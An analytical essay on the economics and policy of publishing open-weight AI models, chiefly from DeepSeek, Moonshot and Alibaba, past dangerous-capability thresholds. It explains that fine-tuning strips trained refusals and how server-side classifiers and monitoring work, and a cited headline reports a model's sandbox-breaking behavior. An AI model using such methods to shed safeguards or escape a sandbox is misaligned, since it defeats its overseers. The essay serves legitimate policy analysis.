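# Why states and companies may keep releasing open-weight AI models past dangerous-capability thresholds

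## Open weights and the thresholds meant to limit their release

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model uses them to predict the next piece of text. They contain nearly everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. A closed model stays on servers its owner controls, and outsiders can use it only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API).

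Most frontier models, meaning the most capable at a given time, are closed. The strongest open-weight models come largely from Chinese companies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as cheaper competitors to the American laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed. Both laboratories have defined levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger protection before outsiders may use it. Much of that protection works only while the model stays on the company's own servers, so a developer who publishes the weights gives it up.

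### What a downloader can do

With the weights and enough computing power, a person can run the model without an account and without leaving a record the developer could read. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own examples. A hospital might do this to make a model better at clinical notes.

The same procedure removes refusals. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, but that behavior is stored in the weights, so further training on examples of compliance gradually removes it. Webster writes that anyone with the computing power can then use the model however they like, "including for cyber attacks or other malign purposes".

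People often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Open-source software has public, human-readable code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Published weights are more like a finished program without its source code, because users can run and alter the model but usually cannot see the training data or rebuild the model from scratch. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that the licence for open weights may restrict modification and redistribution. On Webster's reading, Xi Jinping was referring to open weights, among other things, when he called in July 2026 for encouraging "open source and openness".

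The distinction matters little for misuse, because an attacker needs the weights but not the training data, and a licence clause will not stop someone already planning a crime.

### The hardware a very large model needs

Computing power is a real barrier, at least for the biggest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Yotta Labs (2026), an infrastructure vendor. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the sum is short:

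- 2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 trillion bytes, which is 1.4 terabytes.
- 1,400 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes (the memory of one Nvidia H200, a common AI accelerator chip) = 9.9, so at least ten accelerators.

The model needs more than ten of these chips in practice. Moonshot stores some of the weights at higher precision, so the actual file is 1.56 terabytes and takes twelve chips to hold. The machine also needs memory for the conversation it is processing. Yotta Labs puts the practical minimum at roughly 2 terabytes, or fifteen chips, and reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving customers. Only 104 billion of the parameters, under 4%, are used to produce any one piece of text. This reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next piece may need different parameters.

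Webster notes that hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. He argues that Chinese dissidents are therefore unlikely to build such a system unnoticed, which seems right. The cost is less likely to stop intelligence services or well-funded criminal groups. An attacker does not need to serve thousands of users at once and can rent the machines. At an assumed, purely illustrative price of three dollars an hour per accelerator, sixteen would cost 48 dollars an hour. Fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it, but once one person has removed the refusals and put the altered model online, everyone else needs only the hardware to run it.

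### Why a release cannot be undone

The owner of a closed model can change its mind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A government can also intervene. Shivam reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 model. One order to one company was enough because every user reached the model through that company's servers.

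Developers can't withdraw weights they have published. Once thousands of people have copied a file, deleting the original doesn't remove their copies, and the developer doesn't know everyone who has one. Even regulators who want control seem to accept this. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would cover some advanced models, but weights already public would be exempt, according to an analysis by the site Developers Digest that Shivam cites.

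Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but the tests can underestimate them, and such errors are harder to correct once the weights are public. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its first year of such testing in October 2024, acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. A closed developer that finds such an error can tighten its filters the same day. The publisher of an open-weight model can issue a warning and release a safer successor, but it cannot recall the original.

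### Safeguards that stay on the server

Service-level safeguards are filters and monitoring that run on the provider's machines. Anthropic's 2024 plans set out four layers. Access controls determine which customers get looser rules. Classifiers, which are smaller models that look for dangerous content, check each request and each answer as it appears. Slower monitoring then examines the exchanges in more depth, and a response team patches jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. All four layers are separate from the model's weights, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them.

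Trained refusals are released with the weights, but they are the weaker safeguard even before anyone tampers with them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got through. For this reason, OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers and after-the-fact detection.

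Anthropic's recent models show how much of a product's safety can lie outside the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the two share identical weights. Fable is for everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has those safeguards relaxed. The arrangement continued with version 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the Fable classifiers block a request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older, less capable model instead. If Anthropic published the weights, Fable's extra safeguards would not come with them. Everyone would have something close to Mythos and could fine-tune away whatever refusals remained.

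A downloader could install similar filters, and a responsible company running an open model for its customers may well do so, but someone who wants the model for an attack will leave them out. The filters also cost money. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its own research adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored.

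### Two sets of thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or state requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such levels for hacking, and one of the company's models recently crossed the upper one. The framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

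OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale. A model can do that by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access to such a model.

A model can also reach "Critical" in either of two ways. In the first, it finds flaws unknown to the software's makers and builds working attacks on them (zero-day exploits), at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world systems, without human intervention. In the second, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. At this level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and in the 2025 text it commits to halting development until it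 has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had assessed its earlier models at High. It had settled the question by 1 September. OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

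OpenAI released Astra anyway, after delaying parts of the work, strengthening its protections and judging them sufficient. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and gave it only to vetted customers. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on.

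A threshold of this kind is a condition on release, which OpenAI meets largely with service-level safeguards. An open-weight developer that adopted the same rule could not rely on those safeguards, so it would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights, for instance by leaving relevant material out of the training data, or keep the weights private.

In the Anthropic system card, a model reaches CB-1, a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's policy, adds that the person might have an undergraduate science degree, that the help covers deploying the weapon as well as making or obtaining it, and that the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can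 functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop them.

Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 ability but falls short of CB-2. It still sells the model, using classifiers on its servers to block most biology research tasks in the public version.

### Who sets the thresholds, and whom they bind

In both cases the company wrote the threshold, tested its own model against it and decided what the result meant. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions, according to the OpenAI framework. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release. They did not decide whether Anthropic could release it. A commentary from the Michael Dukakis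 Institute objects that OpenAI sets the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and does the assessment itself, and that nobody outside can say how the threshold compares with another developer's levels.

Most such policies are voluntary. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on the third version of that company's rules, calls them voluntary. Law has begun to cover some of the same matters. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly lists large-scale cyberattack as a systemic risk. But American developers are still asking legislators to create the power to stop a dangerous release. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November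 2026 for a law that would let regulators block one.

A company can also change its own thresholds. In December 2023 OpenAI limited deployment to models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Its 2025 framework allows it to deploy a High model with sufficient safeguards. This change is smaller than it looks because the older score already accounted for safeguards, but no outsider had to approve it. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording covers models that could stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder for a model to cross. Two weeks later, the company described its finding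 that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 as much less clear than for earlier models.

None of these documents binds Moonshot or DeepSeek, but the requirements in them can loosen in response to what other developers do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that several laboratories would share, arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

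### Will those who publish weights stop?

OpenAI expects the abilities it restricts to spread. In an April 2026 action plan on cybersecurity, it wrote that advanced cyber-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, partly because open-source alternatives are improving. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If that gap holds, a developer that usually publishes its weights will soon have a model that OpenAI would call Critical or Anthropic would place at CB-2, and will have to decide whether to publish those weights too.

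There are four competing predictions about that decision:

- Release continues, because the commercial and political rewards of publishing outweigh a danger that falls mostly on other people.
- Revenue closes the best models first, as developers find that they earn more by selling access to a flagship than by giving it away.
- Beijing restricts its companies' releases once it sees a threat to its own security.
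- Developers restrain themselves, because they come to share the fears of the closed laboratories or do not want the blame for a catastrophe.

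## The commercial case for giving weights away

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights lets competitors sell the result. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, has argued since at least 2024 that he gives up little by publishing them. In an interview that year, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a journalist asked whether rivals would quickly copy a technique he had just published. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage in its staff and the know-how they build up together.

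How much a company gives up by releasing a model's weights depends on what it could have earned by keeping the model to itself, and Liang thinks that is not much. An unofficial transcript of his May 2026 talk to investors leaked in July. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, published the full text with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. In the translation by Momentum Works, Liang says that China has far too many companies building these models, that only time and cost separate them, and that none will make windfall profits. If competition is about to push prices down anyway, exclusive control of a model is worth little. This argument is more convincing for a follower than for a leader, because a laboratory that is six months ahead can charge high prices until the others catch up, and publishing the weights would end that at once.

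Liang also says that openness helps him hire. Researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work, and Fortune (2025) renders one of his remarks as "Giving back is an honor, and it attracts talent." The claim is plausible but hard to check, since outsiders don't know why DeepSeek's engineers joined. The benefit may also be shrinking. Liang told investors in 2026 that the shortage of AI talent was temporary and that such shortages usually clear within two or three years.

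### How a free model earns money

Since its R1 model of January 2025, DeepSeek has published its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use or resell them, so a company that runs them on its own machines pays DeepSeek nothing. Yet Liang told investors that business customers were his largest source of revenue. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* concludes that these customers must be paying for the API, where DeepSeek runs the model and charges by the token (a word or part of a word).

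Customers pay because running a very large model takes expensive machines and people who know how to use them. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that a day of R1 traffic was worth $562,027, or 545% more than it cost to run, which implies costs of about $87,000. DeepSeek priced every token at the full rate, including those it gave away, so its actual income was lower. Liang expected a few hundred million dollars from businesses in 2026. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached at least $400 million.

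DeepSeek has raised the price of a model that any cloud company could download and offer for less. *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that on 17 August the company increased the peak-hour price of a million V4-Pro output tokens from 6 yuan to 27 yuan, or about four dollars. It charges half that at other hours. Either DeepSeek had more customers than its chips could serve, or it expected most of them to stay.

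Economists call two goods complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Models and computing power are complements. Suppose a customer will pay up to $10 to have a job done. If the model costs $4, a cloud company can charge at most $6 for the machines, but if the model is free, it can charge up to $10. It can also serve a second customer who values the job at only $5 and would not have paid for both the model and the machines.

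Alibaba is well placed to profit from releasing weights because it also runs China's leading cloud business. On 3 August 2026 it began selling access to its strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, through its own API, and ten days later it published the weights. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters. Most companies that want to run it will therefore have to rent machines, and some will rent them from Alibaba.

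Users of a free model need not buy cloud services from the company that trained it, however. Alibaba's Qwen also runs on Amazon's servers, and Amazon is paid for that use. A free model pays for itself only if enough customers buy cloud services from its developer. That may be one reason Alibaba has changed course more than once on whether to publish its best models. 吕 cites market rumours, which Alibaba had not confirmed, that the company plans to ask large commercial users of Qwen3.8-Max for a share of revenue.

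Chips are a complement too. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in a March 2026 speech that hardware makers now often have to prove their improvements on open models, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026). When the Shanghai company MiniMax published its H3 video model in August, sixteen chipmakers and developer communities, including Huawei's, announced support for it the same day. That support makes the model cheaper to run on more kinds of machines, and MiniMax doesn't have to do all the work itself. The chipmakers also benefit, which probably helps explain why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, campaigns for open models.

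Companies also sell installation services and chatbot subscriptions. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists Moonshot's sources of income as its API, its apps, and engineers who install its models for corporate customers. Its Kimi chatbot has five subscription tiers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). People who subscribe to a chatbot probably wouldn't otherwise have downloaded the weights and rented chips to run them.

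### What a latecomer gains

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. According to Interconnected, a technology newsletter, the response was so poor that the company decided to publish the weights of later models. Practically nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that these models were cheap and good at coding. The later models were also better, so it's unclear how much publishing the weights helped. But publication is particularly useful to an unknown company, because customers have no reason to believe its claims and can use the weights to test the model without signing a contract.

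Some well-known American companies then became users. The coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi K2.6 some of its simpler work, as Fortune (2026) reported. The AI laboratory Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. In August 2026, Chinese companies had developed eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Its customers probably care more about price than most large companies do, so the ranking overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

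Use does not always turn into income. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Zhang quotes in the state-run Global Times, says closed models are products while open ones create ecosystems, and that an ecosystem gives a company a stronger position than API sales alone. The argument has some merit, since a business that has built its tools around Kimi will find the next Kimi the easiest upgrade. But open weights also weaken lock-in, because the same business can move to a cheaper host or keep using the old version indefinitely.

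Chinese developers have a further reason to release model weights. Many foreign buyers will not send confidential data to a server that a Chinese company controls, but open weights let them run the model elsewhere. The American providers Fireworks AI and Together AI host Moonshot's Kimi models on their own infrastructure, so a law firm in Chicago could use one without sending its files to Moonshot. Better models won't remove this concern and may increase it, because companies hand more sensitive work to more capable systems.

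Moonshot could meet part of this demand by licensing the weights privately to a few trusted hosts instead of publishing them. Buyers would have to trust those hosts and couldn't inspect the model or run it in their own buildings, but many would probably accept that. Data security is therefore a better reason to let other companies run the model than to let everyone download it.

Outsiders also improve the models they download. Liang said in 2024 that he hoped other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models so that DeepSeek could concentrate on research. Model developers get feedback from these users and can copy their best ideas, but competitors can copy them too, and users may keep their improvements secret. Neither the MIT licence nor Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires users to share their improvements.

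### Kimi K3 and its licence

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it topped a popular leaderboard for building web interfaces, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China. Customers could use K3 only through Moonshot until the company published the weights on 27 July. Much of the attention therefore came before anyone could download the model, although Moonshot had already promised to release the weights.

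Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, well above the $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and the $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 before its price rise, but below the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable. Moonshot then ran short of machines and had to pause new sign-ups. Computing capacity was already short in March, when CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that some business clients had offered tens of millions of dollars in commitments and guarantees to secure priority access.

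A company in that position gains from letting others run its model, provided they pay. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name. The K3 licence, published in full on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, goes further. It mainly targets "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to the model with real control over its inputs, settings or training data.

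| Who uses K3 | Separate contract with Moonshot? |
|---|---|
| A company, for internal work only | No |
| A company whose product has K3 built into particular features | No, but it must display "Kimi K3" above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| A hosting provider with up to $20 million in revenue over any twelve months | No |
| A hosting provider above $20 million | Yes, before any commercial use |
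| A customer of Moonshot or one of its certified partners | No |

The $20 million figure counts all revenue of the provider and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected calls it "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. The licence doesn't mention a percentage. 吕 reports that Moonshot negotiates a share of up to 30% case by case. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, citing Reuters, says Moonshot sought up to 30% from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those talks were at an early stage and had produced no agreement. Outlook Business reports that a smaller provider, Chinasoft International, disclosed a revenue-sharing deal in July without giving the terms.

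At a 30% revenue share, a host that charges $15 per million output tokens would pay Moonshot $4.50 and cover the cost of the machines from the remaining $10.50. Moonshot would earn that money without buying any chips. The terms may also limit price competition. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), seven providers were already selling K3 on OpenRouter when the weights came out, and most charged the same as Moonshot. A host that owes Moonshot part of its revenue has less room to undercut it, though a shortage of suitable machines could also explain the matching prices.

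The K3 licence makes publishing weights more attractive because a developer can give them to everyone and still charge the companies most able to profit from them. It does very little about misuse, since Moonshot allows fine-tuning and modification without restriction and asks only that users obey applicable law.

### Attention and investors

Both start-ups have so far received much more money from investors than from customers. Moonshot's annualized revenue had reportedly passed $200 million when it raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion. By October it had closed a round at a $50 billion valuation and was aiming for a stock market listing in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. If publishing a model raised that valuation by 1%, Moonshot's owners would gain $500 million, more than twice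 its annualized revenue in May.

DeepSeek's rounds were larger still. The first brought in more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. The other main investors included Tencent, with 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL, with 5 billion (Sinocism, 2026). DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan for the second round, but demand was stronger than expected after a successful model release. It raised about 100 billion in October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* reports that the company has hired a bank to prepare for a possible Shanghai listing.

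It's hard to say how much of this DeepSeek owes to open weights rather than to good models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion while keeping their best models closed, so investors clearly don't insist on openness, though they don't seem to mind it. Fortune (2026) reports that Liang promised in at least one meeting with investors that DeepSeek would keep developing open models. They invested anyway.

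Few of the investors could make Liang break the promise. The Decoder reports that first-round investors invested through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and no way to sell for five years. The exception is a state-backed AI investment fund, which bought its stake directly and can vote. For now, whether DeepSeek publishes its weights depends mainly on Liang.

He has already changed his mind about raising money. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to do so, and in the same interview he said, "We will not change to closed source." About two years later, Yang and colleagues report, Anthropic's Mythos alarmed DeepSeek and prompted it to raise money. The company now plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, which will make revenue harder to ignore.

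### A simple model of the release decision

A developer that cares only about its own interests will publish a model's weights if

**G > s × H**

Here G is what the developer gains by publishing the model instead of keeping it closed: extra sales, investment and recruits, minus the exclusive sales it gives up. H is the extra harm society can expect from publication, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. s is the share of that harm that the developer bears through lawsuits, fines or lost business.

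Take some invented numbers. Publishing gains the developer $50 million, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the developer bears 1% of it.

- Private cost: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million.
- Private result: $50 million − $10 million = a gain of $40 million, so the developer publishes.
- Harm to everyone else: $990 million.

Publication might still be good for society, because users benefit from free models in ways the developer can't charge for. With these numbers, those benefits would have to exceed $950 million. The developer's decision doesn't depend on whether they do. It will publish as long as its share of the harm stays below 5%, where its private cost reaches $50 million.

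Profit is not the only motive, and for Liang it may not be the main one. In the leaked transcript he says that DeepSeek's founders started out of goodwill towards the world and that the company still isn't run to maximize profit. If he values openness for its own sake, G is larger than a purely financial estimate, and he would have to bear a larger share of the harm before he decided not to release weights.

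### What would raise the developer's share

Courts could make developers pay for the damage their models do. Moonshot has tried to rule this out in the last clause of the K3 licence, which provides the model "as is" and disclaims all liability for its use. A hospital that criminals attacked with K3 would not be a party to that licence, so the clause may not stop it from suing. The hospital would still have to show which model the attackers used, persuade a court to hold Moonshot liable for the attack, and collect the money from a company in Beijing.

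Even a victim who could do all this couldn't collect more than the company has, a limit economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the $1 billion of expected harm is a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A company worth $50 billion, Moonshot's valuation in October, can lose at most $50 billion. Its expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $50 million, which is 5% of the expected harm, the share at which the company is indifferent between publishing and not. If the victims have only a one-in-five chance of winning, the expected loss falls to $10 million, the 1% in the original example, and the company publishes.

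Liability deters releases much better when the potential harm is smaller and more likely. A 10% chance of $10 billion in damage is also $1 billion of expected harm, but a $50 billion company could pay that bill in full. With the same one-in-five chance that the victims would win, the company's expected cost is $200 million, so it keeps the weights private. Lawsuits might therefore discourage companies from releasing a model that makes fraud easier but do little to stop them from releasing one that makes pandemics easier.

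Compulsory insurance could close some of that gap. If a law required $100 billion of cover for the trillion-dollar risk and guaranteed payment if the harm occurred, a fair premium would be at least $100 million, twice the gain from publishing. The developer would have to pay it before the release, while it could still decide not to publish. Voluntary insurance wouldn't have this effect, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for the harm has no reason to insure against it. A government would also need some way to impose the rule on a foreign developer whose model anyone can download.

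Reputation matters more as these companies grow, because a company about to list its shares could lose billions if people linked its model to a disaster, while an unknown start-up has little to lose. DeepSeek is already sensitive to bad publicity. It briefly suspended its second round after remarks about US-Chinese competition, widely attributed to Liang, spread on social media. But when an attacker runs downloaded weights, the public may never learn which model was involved, so its developer may escape blame.

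States can punish a company without proving anything in court. The Standard reported on 20 October 2026 that the United States had banned its government agencies from using DeepSeek. Investors put about $15 billion into the company that same month. Penalties like this do little to discourage a dangerous release if a Chinese company expects them whatever it does. To change the company's decision, a government has to make the penalty depend on whether the company releases the model.

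The K3 licence gives Washington more ways to put pressure on Moonshot. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government forbid Americans to download and run open weights, since that might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract to share revenue is easier to block. The Commerce Department could prohibit the transaction on national security grounds, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Either step would hurt Moonshot more as its revenue from American cloud companies grew. Beijing still has more power over these Chinese companies than Washington does, and its fund is the only outside investor in DeepSeek's first funding round with voting rights.

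All these pressures also depend on the developer's estimate of the harm. ChinaTalk notes that in four hours with his investors, Liang never discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that DeepSeek is trying to build. If he thinks the expected harm from publishing is close to zero, then making DeepSeek bear 100% of it instead of 1% barely changes his calculation. An insurer's premium or a regulator's fine would change it, because the amount would depend on their estimate of the danger instead of his.

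## Why Chinese policy favours open models

A government can influence whether companies release model weights by making release more or less profitable. Beijing has so far leaned towards encouraging it. Between July 2025 and July 2026, it endorsed open-source AI in four prominent texts: an international action plan, a cabinet directive, the new five-year plan and a speech by Xi Jinping. But the passages on open source contain no promise of money for companies that publish their models.

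"Open source" in these texts includes open weights as well as ordinary software, programming tools, datasets and the communities that maintain them. A company can therefore support the policy by publishing its tools and smaller models while keeping its flagship closed.

### What the documents promise

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its fifth point calls for cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms for them and shared technical documentation. The plan is an appeal to governments, companies and researchers worldwide, with no budget or binding duties. It also asks for safety guidelines for open-source communities and limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. The plan doesn't define "sensitive", so Beijing could later hold back a model that is good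 at hacking without contradicting it.

A month later the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the whole economy. These matter more within China because the cabinet addressed them to every ministry and provincial government. They call for a "thriving open-source ecosystem" that explicitly includes models. They also tell officials to set up incentives for open-source contributions, and universities to count such work towards students' course credit and academics' professional recognition. The university measures might benefit a doctoral student who improves a public AI library, but they offer little to an engineer at DeepSeek.

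In a separate item, the State Council promises more public funding and better use of government procurement for AI in general, so a closed model could qualify as easily as an open one. The same document encourages companies to develop "Model as a Service" businesses and calls for stronger protection of intellectual property, neither of which requires anyone to publish weights.

The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the chapter on applying AI contains one sentence about strengthening the open-source ecosystem and its supporting mechanisms. A box on AI Plus adds a promise to speed up the development of "globally open-source technology systems". The plan's practical measures are for other things: support for AI chips, government purchases of computing services, bigger tax deductions for research, and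 more public purchasing of products developed in China.

In its annual work report that month, the government also promised to support open-source AI communities. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, quotes the promise in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. He counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in its predecessor, but notes that the plan doesn't stop laboratories such as Alibaba from moving towards closed models. A commentary published by Caixin, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), still called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

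Local governments have also set their own targets. Shanghai aims to incubate more than 200 high-quality open-source projects by 2027, according to China Daily's *Shanghai unveils action plan to boost establishment of open source system* (2025), though none of these has to be a large language model.

Xi's speech at the next World AI Conference, on 17 July 2026, drew by far the most attention. The official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), has one line on open source, in which he urges countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He pledged 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, AI centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and access to a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, but offered nothing for the developers of open models. The same day, the National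 Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other departments published a plan that encourages countries to build open-source communities together. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that they want the resulting ecosystem to be "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed".

### The domestic case for openness

Free models also win China influence abroad, but Beijing has reasons to like them even if no foreigner ever downloads one.

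Chinese policy probably favours open models mainly because they speed up adoption. The State Council wants AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A factory that downloads a free model can adapt it without negotiating with the laboratory that trained it, and can keep its data on its own machines. Many Chinese organisations insist on running their own machines, and state-owned companies and government agencies have long preferred their own data centres. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's rate of cloud use is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

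Small data centres use scarce chips inefficiently, so China's five-year plan promotes public cloud services. If many state companies move to Alibaba's or Huawei's cloud, they will be able to use a closed model hosted there as easily as an open one, and adoption will depend less on open weights.

Chip shortages give Beijing another reason to want companies to share models. American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, and Schaefer thinks this explains much of the plan's emphasis on using existing computing power efficiently. Suppose ten companies each need a specialised model, and that training a general model takes 100 units of computing power while adapting it to one company's needs takes 5 (the numbers are invented). If each company trains and adapts its own model, they use 1,050 units in total, but if they all adapt one shared model, they use 150.

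- Each company trains its own: 10 × (100 + 5) = 1,050 units.
- One company publishes a general model and all ten adapt it: 100 + (10 × 5) = 150 units.

The governance action plan makes the same argument when it recommends sharing basic resources to "avoid redundant investment and resource waste". The actual saving is much smaller, because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all still train their own large general models. Liang complained to his investors that China has too many such companies, which suggests that openness has done little to reduce the duplication.

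Open models also help Chinese chipmakers. A new chip is of little use until popular software runs well on it, and programmers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips first. When a laboratory publishes its weights, engineers at Huawei can test their hardware on the actual model and fix what runs slowly. The State Council asks for progress on chips and their supporting software, and the five-year plan calls for coordinated development of models, chips, cloud services and applications. The chipmakers' same-day support for MiniMax's H3 is an example of this coordination.

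Chinese leaders also fear losing access to foreign technology. At an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, Xi stressed the need for better Chinese chips and software, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the state media summary. Access to foreign AI models is already restricted. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* notes that OpenAI doesn't directly allow users in China, and that Anthropic said it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Chinese use.

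A closed Chinese model would protect China against an American embargo almost as well as an open one. Open weights also give users some protection if a Chinese supplier fails or raises its prices, but that worries Beijing less than an embargo. Laboratories could also help chipmakers by giving them weights privately under contract, but publishing the weights is simpler and reaches small companies and university groups that no laboratory would bother to negotiate with.

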